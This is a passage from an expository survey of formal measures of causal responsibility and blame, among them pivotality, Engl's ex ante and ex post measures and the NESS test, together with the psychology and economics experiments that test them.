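The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative action. N, a number larger than the cost of any available action, determines how much cost reduces blame. If dying costs Bob 100 units and doing nothing costs him none, his blameworthiness is about 0.01 when N = 101 and 0.9 when N = 1,000, so the choice of N can excuse him almost entirely or hardly at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. The modeller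 also chooses which effects count as costs.

When only one person's action can matter, this measure often agrees with the degree of blame. A marksman who refuses to fire lowers the prisoner's chance of dying from 1 to 9/10, so his blameworthiness for firing is 1/10. The measure is also easier to compute. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that it takes time polynomial in the number of situations and available actions, because it doesn't require searching for contingencies.

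But because blameworthiness does not consider contingencies, it is in effect a probabilistic but-for test, and it has the same problem with overdetermination. Suppose the enemy who empties the traveller's bottle is certain that somebody has already poisoned the water. He believes the traveller will die whatever he does, so δ is 0 and he is not blameworthy. If he thinks there is an even chance of poison, his blameworthiness is 1/2. By contrast, in the simple model of the desert case, his degree of blame would be 1/2 if he were certain and 3/4 if he thought the chances were even.

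Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the difficulty in an example about fishermen. The fish stocks will collapse if more than a couple of them fail to limit their catch, and none of them limits it. Each fisherman could justifiably have expected the others to overfish, in which case his own restraint would have achieved almost nothing, so his blameworthiness is low. With N fishermen, each might deserve much less than 1/N of the blame, the share that seems natural. Yet together they could easily have prevented the collapse, and treated as a single agent, their blameworthiness is close to 1. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) addresses this problem by defining the group's blameworthiness first.

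Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure praise differently from blame, by comparing the agent's action with a default action, typically doing nothing. Under the blameworthiness formula, Bob is fully "blameworthy" for Tom's being alive because he could have shot Tom and didn't, but it would be odd to praise him for this.

### Crediting whoever raised the chances

A measure of responsibility can also compare an action with what people usually do. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) proposed such a measure in *Shifting the Blame* to explain whom people punish after someone delegates a decision, and they tested it in the laboratory. In their game, the first player either chooses between two ways to divide 20 points among four people or lets the second player choose. The fair split gives everyone 5 points. The unfair split gives the first and second players 9 each and the other two 1 each.

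An observer who has beliefs about how people usually play this game can assign a probability to the unfair split at every point in it. Bartling and Fischbacher calculate responsibility from the way this probability changes:

1. For each player, add up the changes in the probability that the player's own moves produced. If the total is negative, count it as 0.
2. Divide each player's total by the sum of all the players' totals. If nobody raised the probability, everyone gets 0.
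3. If the event did not happen, set everyone's responsibility to 0.

The last step follows the maxim "no harm, no foul". If the observer is unsure what people usually do, the final measure is an average over the beliefs the observer might hold.

Suppose an observer believes that 20% of first players choose the unfair split, 50% delegate and 30% choose the fair split, and that 60% of second players are unfair when they get to choose. Before anyone moves, the chance of the unfair split is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the first player delegates, the chance rises to 0.6, and if the second player then chooses the unfair split, it rises to 1. The first player produced 0.1 of the total rise of 0.5, so their responsibility is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The second player produced the other 0.4, so their responsibility is 0.8. A first player who chose the unfair split directly would have a responsibility of 1.

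Now suppose that the first player cannot choose the unfair split and that half of first players delegate. The initial chance of the unfair split is only 0.3, because it can now happen only through delegation. Delegating again raises the chance to 0.6, but this is now 0.3 of a total rise of 0.7, so the first player's responsibility is about 0.43. Delegating has the same consequences as before, but the first player is more responsible because the observer now compares delegating with usual behaviour that is less likely to lead to the unfair split.

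Bartling and Fischbacher assign no responsibility to chance, since only people can be responsible. This can make a person's responsibility jump suddenly. Suppose the first player, under the first set of beliefs, delegates to a die instead of a person. If the die's chance of giving the unfair split is above 40%, delegating raises the overall probability of that split. The first player is the only person who raised it, and so bears full responsibility for an unfair result. At 40% or below, the first player bears none. Bartling and Fischbacher average over several beliefs partly to smooth such jumps.

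Engl objects that under this measure an action everyone expected carries no responsibility, even if it was pivotal. Suppose a team finishes a project early only if every member works on the first day, and everyone expects them all to do so. They all work, and the project finishes early. Any one of them could have delayed it, but none of them raised the probability of success, which was already 1, so none of them is responsible under this measure.

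The uncertainty in the observer's beliefs partly answers this objection. If four workers decide one after another, and the observer thinks each has a 99% chance of working, each raises the probability of success a little and receives about a quarter of the responsibility. That is still far less than the full responsibility Engl thinks a pivotal worker should have. The objection also applies when nothing is certain. If only 30% of second players are unfair in the original game, delegating lowers the chance of the unfair split from 35% to 30%. A first player who delegates then has no responsibility for an unfair result, although choosing the fair split would have prevented it. Likewise, anyone who behaves no worse than average has no responsibility under this measure.

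Engl also writes that the responsibilities in this measure always sum to one, but his example shows that they can sum to zero. Bartling and Fischbacher say only that the sum cannot exceed one.

### Engl's distance from pivotality

Engl returns to pivotality and builds a measure that works for games in which players move at the same time, in turn or repeatedly. A player's strategy is a plan for what to do at every point where the player might have to choose. Chance counts as an extra player whose moves have known probabilities.

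Take an agent i with strategy sᵢ, write s₋ᵢ for the strategies of all the other players, and suppose that together they bring about an event x. Engl first collects the combinations of strategies that would make i pivotal. This pivotality set contains every combination (sᵢ, s̃₋ᵢ) that meets two conditions:

- x still happens when i plays sᵢ and the others play s̃₋ᵢ.
- Agent i has some other strategy sᵢ′ that would change the event if the others played s̃₋ᵢ.

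The combinations must also lead to the point where i actually made a first move, so that nobody is responsible for events in parts of the game that play never reached. The distance from pivotality, d, is the smallest number of other players who would have to change strategy to turn the actual combination into one from this set. It is 0 if i was already pivotal and infinite if the set is empty.

Engl's example is a hiring committee of five members who decide by majority vote. Four vote to hire an applicant and the fifth votes against. Consider member 1, who voted yes. This vote is pivotal whenever exactly two of the other four vote yes, which can happen in six ways, so the pivotality set has six members. Three of them require one change, because one of the three other yes voters would have to switch to no. The remaining three require three changes, because the dissenter would have to vote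 yes and two yes voters would have to vote no. The smallest number is one, so d = 1. (The paper also counts two changes to a combination in which only member 1 and one other person vote yes, but the committee would not hire the applicant in that case, so this combination is not in the set.)

Engl then converts the distance into ex post causal responsibility, which is responsibility judged after the outcome is known:

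- ex post responsibility = E[1/(1+d)]

E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The formula uses it because some things may remain uncertain even after the game is over. In the committee, everyone's vote is known, so member 1 has a responsibility of 1/(1+1) = 1/2 for the decision to hire. If the vote had been 3–2, each yes voter would have been pivotal, with a responsibility of 1. After a 5–0 vote, each would have a responsibility of 1/3. The member who voted against hiring has an infinite distance and a responsibility of 0, because a vote against hiring can never be pivotal for the decision to hire.

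The formula comes from Chockler and Halpern, and Engl says that any function would do if it decreases with distance, and does so more slowly as the distance grows. Unlike them, he counts a player's whole strategy as one change, however many actions it contains, so adding irrelevant actions or players to the game does not alter anyone's responsibility. Every change counts equally, though Engl suggests that the distance could be extended to include how costly the changes are. He also warns that it needs adjusting for actions that come in amounts, where the question is how much each person contributed.

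A game between Chris and Dan shows why responsibility depends on how many strategies would have to change, not how many moves. They take turns, with two moves each. The result is fair only if both choose "right" every time, and if either chooses "down", the game ends with an unfair result. Suppose Chris plans always to choose "down" and Dan always to choose "right". Chris would have to change both of his moves to get the fair result, but that is one change of strategy, so he is pivotal and fully responsible. If both plan to choose "down", Chris's responsibility falls to 1/2 because Dan would have to change his strategy too.

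### What would have happened otherwise

Uncertainty can remain after the outcome when a player never had the chance to act. In another of Engl's examples, Alex decides whether to insult Bea. If he does, she either retaliates, which starts a fight, or ignores him, which avoids one. If she retaliates, both are fully responsible for the fight, since either could have prevented it. If she ignores the insult, she alone is responsible for the peace, because Alex cannot be pivotal for avoiding a fight after insulting her.

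Suppose instead that Alex doesn't insult her. Whether his restraint kept the peace depends on what Bea would have done, and nobody will ever find out. If she would have retaliated, which has probability p, he was pivotal. If she would have ignored him, there would have been no fight anyway, and her strategy would have to change before he became pivotal, so d = 1. His ex post responsibility for the peace is therefore:

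- p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = p + (1 − p)/2

If Bea is irritable and would have retaliated with a probability of 90%, his responsibility is 0.95. If she is stoic and the probability is 10%, it is still 0.55. It can never fall below 1/2, because he is at most one change away from being pivotal.

The same reasoning can give odd results. Three people vote in turn on whether to divide some money unequally, and an unequal division needs two votes. The first votes for it and the other two vote against, so the division is equal. Engl's measure gives the first voter some responsibility for this equal division. If the first voter had voted against inequality, the other two might both have voted for it, since their strategies can depend on the first vote. Engl concedes that people are unlikely to think of this possibility.

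### Responsibility before the outcome

Ex post responsibility does not depend on how likely the event was when the agent acted. Engl imagines two people who each fire a gun. The first has a 90% chance of killing an innocent bystander and the second a 10% chance. If a bystander dies in both cases, both shooters were pivotal and each has an ex post responsibility of 1, but Engl thinks the first is more responsible. If the first shooter misses, their ex post responsibility for a death is 0, even though they took a 90% risk of killing someone.

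He therefore adds ex ante causal responsibility, which is the same expected value of 1/(1+d) evaluated at the time of the agent's first decision. The first shooter's ex ante responsibility for a death is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the second's is 0.1, whether or not anyone dies. Similarly, Alex's ex ante responsibility for a fight is 0.9 if he insults the irritable Bea and 0.1 if he insults the stoic one.

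Overall responsibility is a weighted average of the two:

- overall responsibility = γ × ex ante responsibility + (1 − γ) × ex post responsibility

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to the person who is judging. With γ = 1, only the ex ante part counts, and with γ = 0, only the ex post part. (Engl's sentence after the formula has these the wrong way round.) If the two parts have equal weight, the shooters score as follows:

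| Shooter | Ex ante | Overall, if the bystander dies | Overall, if the bystander lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of killing | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 10% chance of killing | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Luck affects the score considerably, so a careless shot that kills someone scores higher than a nearly certain shot that misses. A judge who dislikes this can raise the weight γ, and at γ = 1 luck has no effect. Engl does not say which weight is correct, since he expects people to differ.

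The ex ante part also addresses a weakness of the original measure, which assigns the same degree of responsibility whether the other voters were undecided or had made up their minds long ago. Suppose a member of the hiring committee votes yes and each of the other four has a 50% probability of voting yes. Averaging 1/(1+d) over all the ways they might vote gives the member an ex ante responsibility of about 0.52 for hiring the applicant. If the probability is 90%, the responsibility falls to about 0.41, because the others will probably produce a majority without the member's vote. If it is 10%, the responsibility is only about 0.05, because the applicant will probably lose anyway. If the final vote is 4–1 for hiring, the ex post part is 1/2 in all three cases.

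Ex ante responsibility resembles the degree of blame, as both are expected values of one over one plus a number of changes. Chockler and Halpern, however, take the probabilities from what the agent believed or should have believed, while Engl takes them from the strategies that people actually play and from the known odds of chance events. If the first shooter sincerely believes that the gun is empty, the degree of blame relative to that belief is 0, but the ex ante responsibility is still 0.9. (When Engl applies the theory to people who punish others, he uses the punisher's beliefs about these strategies.)

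Engl's measure differs most clearly from Bartling and Fischbacher's in their own game. The first player delegates, and the second, who is unfair 60% of the time, chooses the unfair split. For Engl, the first player was pivotal, since choosing the fair split would have prevented this, so the ex post part is 1. The ex ante part is 0.6, the probability that delegating would lead to the unfair split. Weighting the two parts equally gives the first player an overall responsibility of 0.8 and the second player 1. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Under both measures, delegating makes the first player less responsible than choosing the unfair split directly, but under Engl's, the second player's responsibility does not reduce the first's.

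### Substitutes and complements

The amounts add up to more than one here because the two players needed each other. Economists call agents complements for an event if it requires all of them, and substitutes if any one of them is enough. If an event needs both of two people to act, each is pivotal and has a responsibility of 1. If either would have been enough and both acted, each has a distance of 1 and a responsibility of 1/2. The desert traveller's enemies are substitutes, whereas people who write a book together may be complements if the book cannot succeed without each of them.

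The committee lies between these extremes. In general, if an event needs at least t people to act and w people do, then w − t of the others must change before any one of the w becomes pivotal. Each therefore has an ex post responsibility of 1/(1 + w − t). This equals 1 when everyone who acted was needed (w = t), however large the group is, and 1/w when one person would have been enough (t = 1). A larger group reduces each person's responsibility only if it increases the surplus, w − t. A simple diffusion rule, which divides responsibility by the number of people involved, would treat ten indispensable workers the same as ten redundant ones.

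The same people can be complements for one event and substitutes for its opposite. Suppose an editor needs reports from several referees before deciding on a paper. The decision comes early only if all the referees start immediately, so a single late referee delays it. If all n referees are punctual, each is fully responsible for the early decision. If all n are late, each has only 1/n of the responsibility for the delay, because a referee could prevent it only if the other n − 1 were punctual.

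Engl uses this asymmetry to predict how people behave if they dislike being responsible for a bad result. A referee who would start at once when working alone, to avoid feeling bad about a delay, may put the work off when all the other referees are late too. This shared lateness sustains itself more easily in larger groups. Punctuality can also sustain itself, because a referee who is late when the others are on time bears the whole responsibility for the delay.

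One person can determine whether everyone in a group works or shirks. In one of Engl's examples, the first of four workers always shirks, the second shirks if at least one other person does, the third if at least two others do, and the fourth only if all three others do. The first worker's shirking reduces the second's responsibility for the delay enough that the second shirks too, and so on until nobody works. If someone who never shirks replaces the first worker, the other three all work, because too few people would share responsibility for a delay for any of them to shirk, and the project finishes early.

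## Whether people judge responsibility this way

Engl's predictions about late referees and shirking workers assume that people feel less responsible the further they are from being pivotal. Psychologists had been testing a similar assumption for about a decade, mostly by describing a team's result and asking people how responsible each member was for it.

### Substitutes and complements in team games

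In 2010 Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested Chockler and Halpern's responsibility measure, 1/(k+1), with a triangle-counting game, which Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) describe in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*. Each participant joined three imaginary players on a team, and all four had to estimate, under time pressure, how many triangles a complicated figure contained. Some teams won if at least one estimate was exactly right, some only if every estimate was within two of the right answer, and some if the four errors added up to six or less. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the result, including their own, from 0 to 10.

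When one exact answer was enough to win, or one bad answer enough to lose, players got less credit or blame for giving such an answer the more of their teammates had also given one. The formula explained the ratings better than the but-for test. But participants also cared how bad an answer was. If the limit was two, a player who was off by four got more blame than one who was off by three, although both had exceeded it.

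Every player in these games had the same role, so two simpler explanations also fit the results. People might divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed, or they might excuse a failure because so many others failed at the same task. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) therefore gave teammates different roles. They told 83 education students in Jerusalem about four chefs on a television show who had to produce two starters, a main course and a dessert. The team succeeded if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter were good. For each starter chef, the other starter chef was a substitute and the remaining two were complements.

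If all four dishes fail, a starter chef becomes pivotal when the main course and the dessert are changed to successes, so k = 2. If one of those two dishes was good, k falls to 1. If the other starter was good, k rises to 3, because that starter would also have to fail. If blame were divided equally among the chefs who failed, the starter chef's blame would rise by the same amount in both cases. On a seven-point scale, the chef's average blame was 5.55 when everyone failed, 5.43 when a complement (the main course or the dessert) succeeded, and only 4.46 when the substitute (the other starter) did.

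A second experiment, with 61 psychology students in London, used the same structure for a computer game in which players had to click often enough on a dot that jumped around the screen. Players A and B were substitutes, and the team also needed both C and D. The experiment added a case in which A was pivotal.

| Who succeeded | k for player A | 1/(k+1) | Equal share of the blame | A's average blame (0–10) |
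|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3.69 |
| Nobody | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.75 |
| Only C | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 6.95 |

The average ratings come in the order that 1/(k+1) predicts, but the differences between them do not match the formula. A player's blame should double when k falls from 1 to 0, but it rose by only about a sixth. People may not use a slider in proportion to the responsibility they have in mind, so this mismatch alone is weak evidence against the formula. A more serious problem is that lowering k from 2 to 1 made no significant difference in either experiment, or in a third that Zultan and colleagues ran.

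The case in which only B succeeded also helps in choosing between definitions of cause. Zultan and colleagues count changes. Under the 2005 and 2015 definitions, A's failure is not a cause of the loss, because B had already supplied what the team needed from the pair, so A's degree would be 0. Participants still gave A 3.69 out of 10. This fits a plain count like Engl's better, unless they were only penalizing A for a poor performance.

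Participants also distinguished between players whom the formula treats alike. When all four failed, each was two changes from being pivotal, but participants blamed C and D more than A and B. Zultan and colleagues suggest that the number of routes matters. A becomes pivotal only if C and D both succeed, whereas C becomes pivotal if D succeeds together with either A or B. They combine the routes into a single number of changes, where nᵢ is the number of changes along route i:

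- N = 1 / Σ(1/nᵢ)

Responsibility is then 1/(N+1). C has two routes of two changes each, so N = 1 and C's responsibility is 1/2, while A's remains 1/3. In the third experiment, 40 Americans judged a team that needed D and either C or both A and B to succeed. If everyone fails, the new formula gives D a responsibility of 0.6, C 1/2, and A and B 1/3 each. Average blame out of 20 was 19.25 for D, 15.35 for C, 13.35 for B and 13.00 for A.

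The formula fails in larger groups, however. In the 11–0 election there are 252 ways to choose the five voters who must switch, so N is 5/252 and each winner's responsibility is about 0.98. After a 7–4 vote it is about 0.86. The formula thus assigns each winning voter more responsibility in a landslide than in a fairly close race, which is the opposite of what Chockler and Halpern wanted to capture.

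### How important someone looked beforehand

If any one bystander could have stopped an attack and nobody tried, every bystander was pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1, however large the crowd. Yet people tend to feel less responsible when others could also help. Lagnado and colleagues explain this with criticality, which is how important a person's contribution looks before anyone has acted. A lone bystander is much more critical than one of twenty.

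They use a simple rule to measure it. A player whose success the team cannot do without has a criticality of 1, and players who can each do the same job divide the 1 equally. Responsibility is then a weighted average of criticality and the earlier measure, plus a constant α:

- responsibility = α + w × criticality + (1 − w) × 1/(k+1)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose it to fit the data. In their experiment, 40 people recruited online first rated how critical player A was in eight kinds of team, and then how responsible A was for the results of dot-clicking games. The simple rule had a correlation of 0.97 with the criticality ratings (a perfect match would be 1).

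Both parts of the formula affected how much responsibility people assigned. In one group of games, A was always indispensable and only k varied. A's average responsibility rating, out of 100, was 48 when k was 2, about 58 when k was 1, and 82 and 90 in the two games where A was pivotal. In another pair of games, k stayed at 1, and A's average rating rose from 25 to 66 as A's criticality rose from 1/3 to 1.

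Criticality and pivotality can rank two cases in opposite orders. Suppose all four players on a team fail. If the team needed only one success, A was pivotal but had a criticality of only 1/4. If it needed all four, A had a criticality of 1 but was three changes away from being pivotal. Participants held A more responsible in the second case, even though A's success alone would not have saved the team. The formula gives this result only if w is greater than 1/2, so that criticality counts for more than pivotality.

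| Model | Correlation with ratings | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality alone | 0.67 | 22.4 |
| 1/(k+1) alone | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| Criticality and the but-for test | 0.89 | 13.9 |
| Criticality and 1/(k+1) | 0.90 | 10.8 |

Adding criticality improved the fit much more than replacing the but-for test with a graded measure did. However, the experiment was poorly suited to comparing the but-for test with the graded measure, because their predictions for these games were nearly the same. The but-for test cannot explain why a player whose success would have changed nothing still scored 48 for responsibility.

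People's judgments of criticality depend on more than the probability of being pivotal. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of success. If one success is enough, A is pivotal when B fails, and if the team needs both, A is pivotal when B succeeds. The probability is 1/2 either way, but people consider A more critical when the team needs both.

Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, found that people consider only the ways in which the group could succeed. A player's criticality is the probability that the player was pivotal, given that the team won. In a two-player team, suppose the four combinations of success and failure are equally likely. If one success is enough, the team wins in three of the four cases, and A is pivotal in one of those three, so A's criticality is 1/3. If both players must succeed, the team wins in one case, and A is pivotal in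 it, so A's criticality is 1.

In the first experiment, 40 people rated how critical each player was to a team that needed either A alone or both B and C. The simple rule gives all three players a criticality of 1/2, but participants rated A at 17.2 out of 20 and B at 12.0, as the new model predicts. In another experiment, 70 students in London also learned how often each player had succeeded in ten practice rounds. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the average ratings, and it was the best of the five models for 50 of the 70 students. It correctly predicts that among substitutes, the more skilled player looks more critical. But it wrongly predicts that three equally skilled substitutes look less critical when they are all good than when they are all poor. The students rated them about the same in both cases.

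The instructions mentioned how critical each player was for the team's *success*, which may have directed the students' attention to wins. But participants in the 2013 experiment were asked about the team's outcome, and when Gerstenberg and colleagues reanalysed those ratings, the model based on wins again did far better than a model based on losses or one that combined the two.

### Unexpected votes

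Chockler and Halpern's main example was an election, and Halpern later helped to test it. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, showed 208 online participants the votes of political committees with three or five members. The researchers varied the members' parties, the party that supported the policy, the votes, and the number of votes needed to pass it. This produced 170 situations, and each participant saw 17 of them. Participants considered a member whose vote matched the outcome and rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible that member was for it.

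Ratings rose as members came closer to being pivotal, regardless of how many votes were needed. In a statistical model that held the other factors fixed, raising 1/(k+1) from 1/5 to 1 added about 12 points. Voting alone had a larger effect. In a committee of five, a member whose vote nobody else shared scored about 22 points higher than one whose vote everybody shared. Voting against one's own party added about 4 points, and voting for a policy instead of against it added about 9. Participants also gave slightly more responsibility to members with higher criticality. Together these factors explained 62% of the variation in the average ratings.

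Gerstenberg and colleagues attribute the effect of voting alone to surprise, since a vote is less expected if few others cast it. But participants rated only members who had voted with the outcome, so the number of people who voted the same way was also the number who had helped to cause it. A lone voter may therefore have been rated highly either because the vote was surprising or because nobody else contributed to the outcome.

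Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, analyse what appear to be the same data. They use the member's party and the other votes to estimate how surprising each vote was, and they count the causes separately. Each additional vote on the winning side lowered a member's responsibility rating by about 5.5 points. Surprise still helped to predict the ratings, but including it raised the model's correlation with the average ratings only from 0.76 to 0.77.

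They think surprise matters because an unexpected act reveals something about a person's character. A Republican who votes with the Democrats is probably following a personal conviction, whereas a loyal vote could be due to the party. To check this more directly, they asked 40 other people how surprising and how important individual votes were. Together these answers predicted the responsibility ratings in the 24 situations common to both experiments, with a correlation of 0.86. Importance had about three times as much weight as surprise.

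Pivotality mattered much less when the vote was about something immoral. In a further experiment, Langenhoff and colleagues analysed answers from 236 people. Some judged committee members who had voted to change the font of government documents to Arial, and others judged members who had voted to bring back corporal punishment in schools. Increasing 1/(k+1) from 1/2 to 1 added about 19 points of responsibility for the font vote and about 4 for the corporal punishment vote, where the data were compatible with no effect. A third group rated how morally wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment. Their average rating was 89 out of 100 and did not depend on how the other members had voted.

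A committee member who votes for a bad policy therefore gains little by pointing out that it would have passed anyway. People may still measure causal responsibility the same way in moral cases as in others, because when asked how "responsible" someone is for corporal punishment in schools, many probably answer a question about blame rather than about causation.

### Who would have stepped in

In all these experiments, the only people who could affect the outcome were members of the team or committee. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied what happens when someone else could have taken a member's place. In their imaginary village, building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. If the chosen carpenter cannot help, the villagers ask the other carpenters one by one. If carpenter i would agree with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding a replacement is:

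- replaceability = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol Π means multiplying together the terms for all the other carpenters. If each would agree with probability 1/2, replaceability is 0.5 with one spare carpenter, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three. Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that people hold a contributor less responsible when replaceability is higher, and that each additional replacement makes less difference than the last.

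The first experiment had 100 participants. Half judged how responsible craftspeople were for a ship they had built, and half judged how responsible gears were for a machine working. Each craftsperson or gear had between zero and three possible replacements. Responsibility ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the largest drop was between none and one. The model's predictions had a correlation with the average ratings of 0.99 for craftspeople and 0.96 for gears.

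The differences were fairly small, however, and not everyone's judgments showed them. A model in which every contributor is equally responsible better fit the judgments of 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople and 13 of the 50 who judged gears. One participant explained that the ship needed all three professions, so they all shared equally in its success.

Having more replacements also makes the group larger, so this experiment could not rule out that people assign less responsibility just because a group is larger. In a second experiment, Wu and Gerstenberg therefore varied how busy the spare craftspeople were and how brittle the spare gears were. People's judgments depended on this too. Because gears have no character, the results for gears also show that character cannot explain the whole effect.

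Replaceability is closely related to pivotality. If nobody would have replaced the carpenter, the ship would not exist without that carpenter's work. So in a model that includes the reserve carpenters, the probability that the carpenter was pivotal is 1 − replaceability. The experiments show that most people take the reserve carpenters into account, even though those carpenters did nothing.

### Tests from economics

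Engl tested his measure on 99 people in a laboratory in Cologne in 2018. They read about two people, A and B, whose choices led to an unspecified event, and said whether A was "not at all", "little", "medium" or "very" responsible for it. Participants earned 6 euros if their answer to a randomly chosen scenario was the most common one in their session, so they were reporting what they expected others to think. Each scenario had two versions, and Engl's measure gives A more responsibility in the version listed first.

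| Scenario | Participants | Version | "Very" responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both choose the option that leads to the event | 99 | Both choices were needed | 58% |
| | | Either choice was enough | 35% |
| The event needs matching choices, and they match | 60 | B had a 90% chance of matching A | 88% |
| | | B had a 10% chance of matching A | 27% |
| A leaves the decision to B | 39 | A could have prevented the event | 26% |
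| | | A could not have prevented it | 5% |
| A causes the event directly, so B never acts | 39 | B would have prevented it with 90% probability | 87% |
| | | B would have prevented it with 10% probability | 41% |

All four differences were statistically significant. When either choice was enough, neither person was pivotal, but only 6% said A was not at all responsible. This supports a graded measure over the but-for test. The last scenario is much like Wu and Gerstenberg's village, because A is less responsible if B would probably have caused the event anyway.

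The third scenario also provides evidence against the measure. A could have caused event X directly but left the decision to B, who chose X. Engl's measure gives A no responsibility for X, because A had no way to prevent it, but 74% of participants gave A at least a little. In the second scenario, A was pivotal in both versions, so the difference in judgments must come from the probabilities. That fits the ex ante part of Engl's measure, but someone who chooses an option with a 90% chance of causing an event also looks more likely to have wanted it. Participants also saw both versions on the same screen, so they may have assumed that the difference between them should matter.

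Experiments with real consequences, such as Bartling and Fischbacher's delegation game, avoid some of these problems. Engl says his measure can explain the finding that delegation reduces blame. He also reports that it predicts punishment in existing experiments after he controls for several other motives. But Bartling and Fischbacher's measure also predicts that delegation reduces blame, so that finding alone does not favour either measure.

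In an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), each person in a group of eight decided whether to take extra money. If even one of them took it, the group's decision harmed others. A person who took the money would be pivotal if nobody else did, but would have an ex post responsibility of only 1/8 under Engl's measure if all seven others took it too. Engl analysed the data and found that people were more likely to take the money the more of the others they expected to take it. This would be expected if people dislike being responsible for harm, but also if people who have decided to take the money assume, or tell themselves, that others will do the same.

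Traders in a market have a similar excuse, since they can reason that if they refuse a deal, someone else will accept it. Wu and Gerstenberg cite an experiment by Falk and Szech (2013) in which more participants were willing to have a mouse killed for a fixed sum of money when trading in a market than when deciding alone.

### Which additions the data require

The pivotality account's best-supported claim is that responsibility depends on how people's actions combine. A teammate's success can lower a player's blame or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the two are substitutes or complements, and no rule that divides blame by the number of people predicts this. There is also good evidence that people who were not pivotal keep some responsibility, usually more the closer they came to being pivotal. The formula 1/(k+1) has much weaker support. Engl's view that any suitably decreasing function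 could replace it is safer, but it still doesn't explain why moving from two changes away from being pivotal to one so often had no effect.

Some of the additions fit easily into the account. A model can include possible replacements as further agents, and a measure with an ex ante part can already include criticality if it considers only the group's possible successes. Party loyalty, the size of a player's error and the immorality of a policy are harder to include, because they can change a person's rating without changing k. They may affect blame more than causal responsibility, but participants rarely had a chance to rate the two separately. Most participants were also outsiders judging imaginary teams, with no reason to excuse themselves or accuse anyone else.

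## Dividing responsibility within a group

The formula 1/(k+1) scores each person separately, based on the nearest case in which that person would have been pivotal. Other methods start from coalitions, which here means any sets of agents, whether or not they agreed to cooperate. These methods identify which coalitions did enough to bring about the event, or which could have prevented it.

### Necessary elements of a sufficient set

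Legal theorists who find the but-for test too narrow often prefer the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An action passes if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the event but would not have been sufficient without it. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, illustrate this with three walkers who lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger. Any two could have lifted it, so none of the three was pivotal. But any two form a sufficient set, and neither could have lifted the tree alone, so by this test all three helped to cause the rescue.

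Braham and van Hees turn the test into a condition on games. Person i made a causal contribution to an event if i belongs to some coalition T for which two things are true:

- What the members of T actually did guarantees the event, whatever everyone else does.
- What the members of T other than i did does not guarantee it.

In the 11–0 election, any six votes guarantee Mr B's victory and any five do not, so all eleven voters made a causal contribution. In the 6–5 election, the six who voted for him did. The test therefore shows which voters were causes but not how much each contributed, and Braham and van Hees assign no amounts of responsibility.

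For moral responsibility, Braham and van Hees also require that the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause. Suppose two snipers shoot a man at the same moment, and the first knew that the second would shoot in any case. The first could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being a cause of the death, so Braham and van Hees hold him responsible. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, he would not be blameworthy, because his shot did not make the death more likely.

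The test can go wrong when people have conditional plans. Suppose one assassin poisons a man in the morning, and another plans to shoot the man in the afternoon only if he has not been poisoned. The second assassin never fires, but his plan alone guarantees the death, so he counts as a cause under the test. Braham and van Hees concede that this is counterintuitive and suggest applying the test to the moves people actually make.

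### Causes that work through other events

Sander Beckers raises a more general objection in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), pointing out that Braham and van Hees let people's strategies determine the outcome directly, with no events in between. Suppose two assassins fire and the faster one's bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the other bullet misses. As with Suzy and Billy, a model that records only who fired counts both shots as causes.

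Adding variables for the two hits does not solve the problem. The faster assassin's hit is now enough by itself for the death, but his shot is not, because the test allows everything outside the set to vary, including whether the bullet hits. The shot therefore fails the direct test, which misses causes that work through an intermediate event.

Applying the test link by link, from the shot to the hit and from the hit to the death, fixes this problem but counts too many things as causes. Suppose the faster assassin doesn't fire and the other kills the victim. Because the faster assassin didn't fire, the first bullet didn't hit, which allowed the second bullet to hit, which killed the victim. Each link passes the test, so not shooting the victim counts as a cause of his death.

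Beckers therefore also requires that some alternative action would not have produced the same outcome through the same chain of variables or part of it. Not firing no longer counts as a cause, because firing would have killed the victim by a shorter route through the same variables. When the faster assassin does fire, his shot still counts as a cause, because without it the other bullet would have hit and killed the victim, and that hit is not on the chain from his shot to the death.

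Beckers also rejects the idea that people should above all avoid being a cause. Suppose a bomb has two switches, wired so that either one sets it off. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on the first. If he turns on the second, the bomb is certain to explode, but there is only a 40% chance that his choice will be a cause. If he leaves it off, there is a 60% chance of an explosion, and the wiring would make his choice one of its causes. To minimize his chance of being a cause, he would have to turn on the switch and make the explosion certain. Beckers concludes that an agent should first make the harm as unlikely as possible, and consider the chance of causing it only to break ties.

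### Sharing out a total

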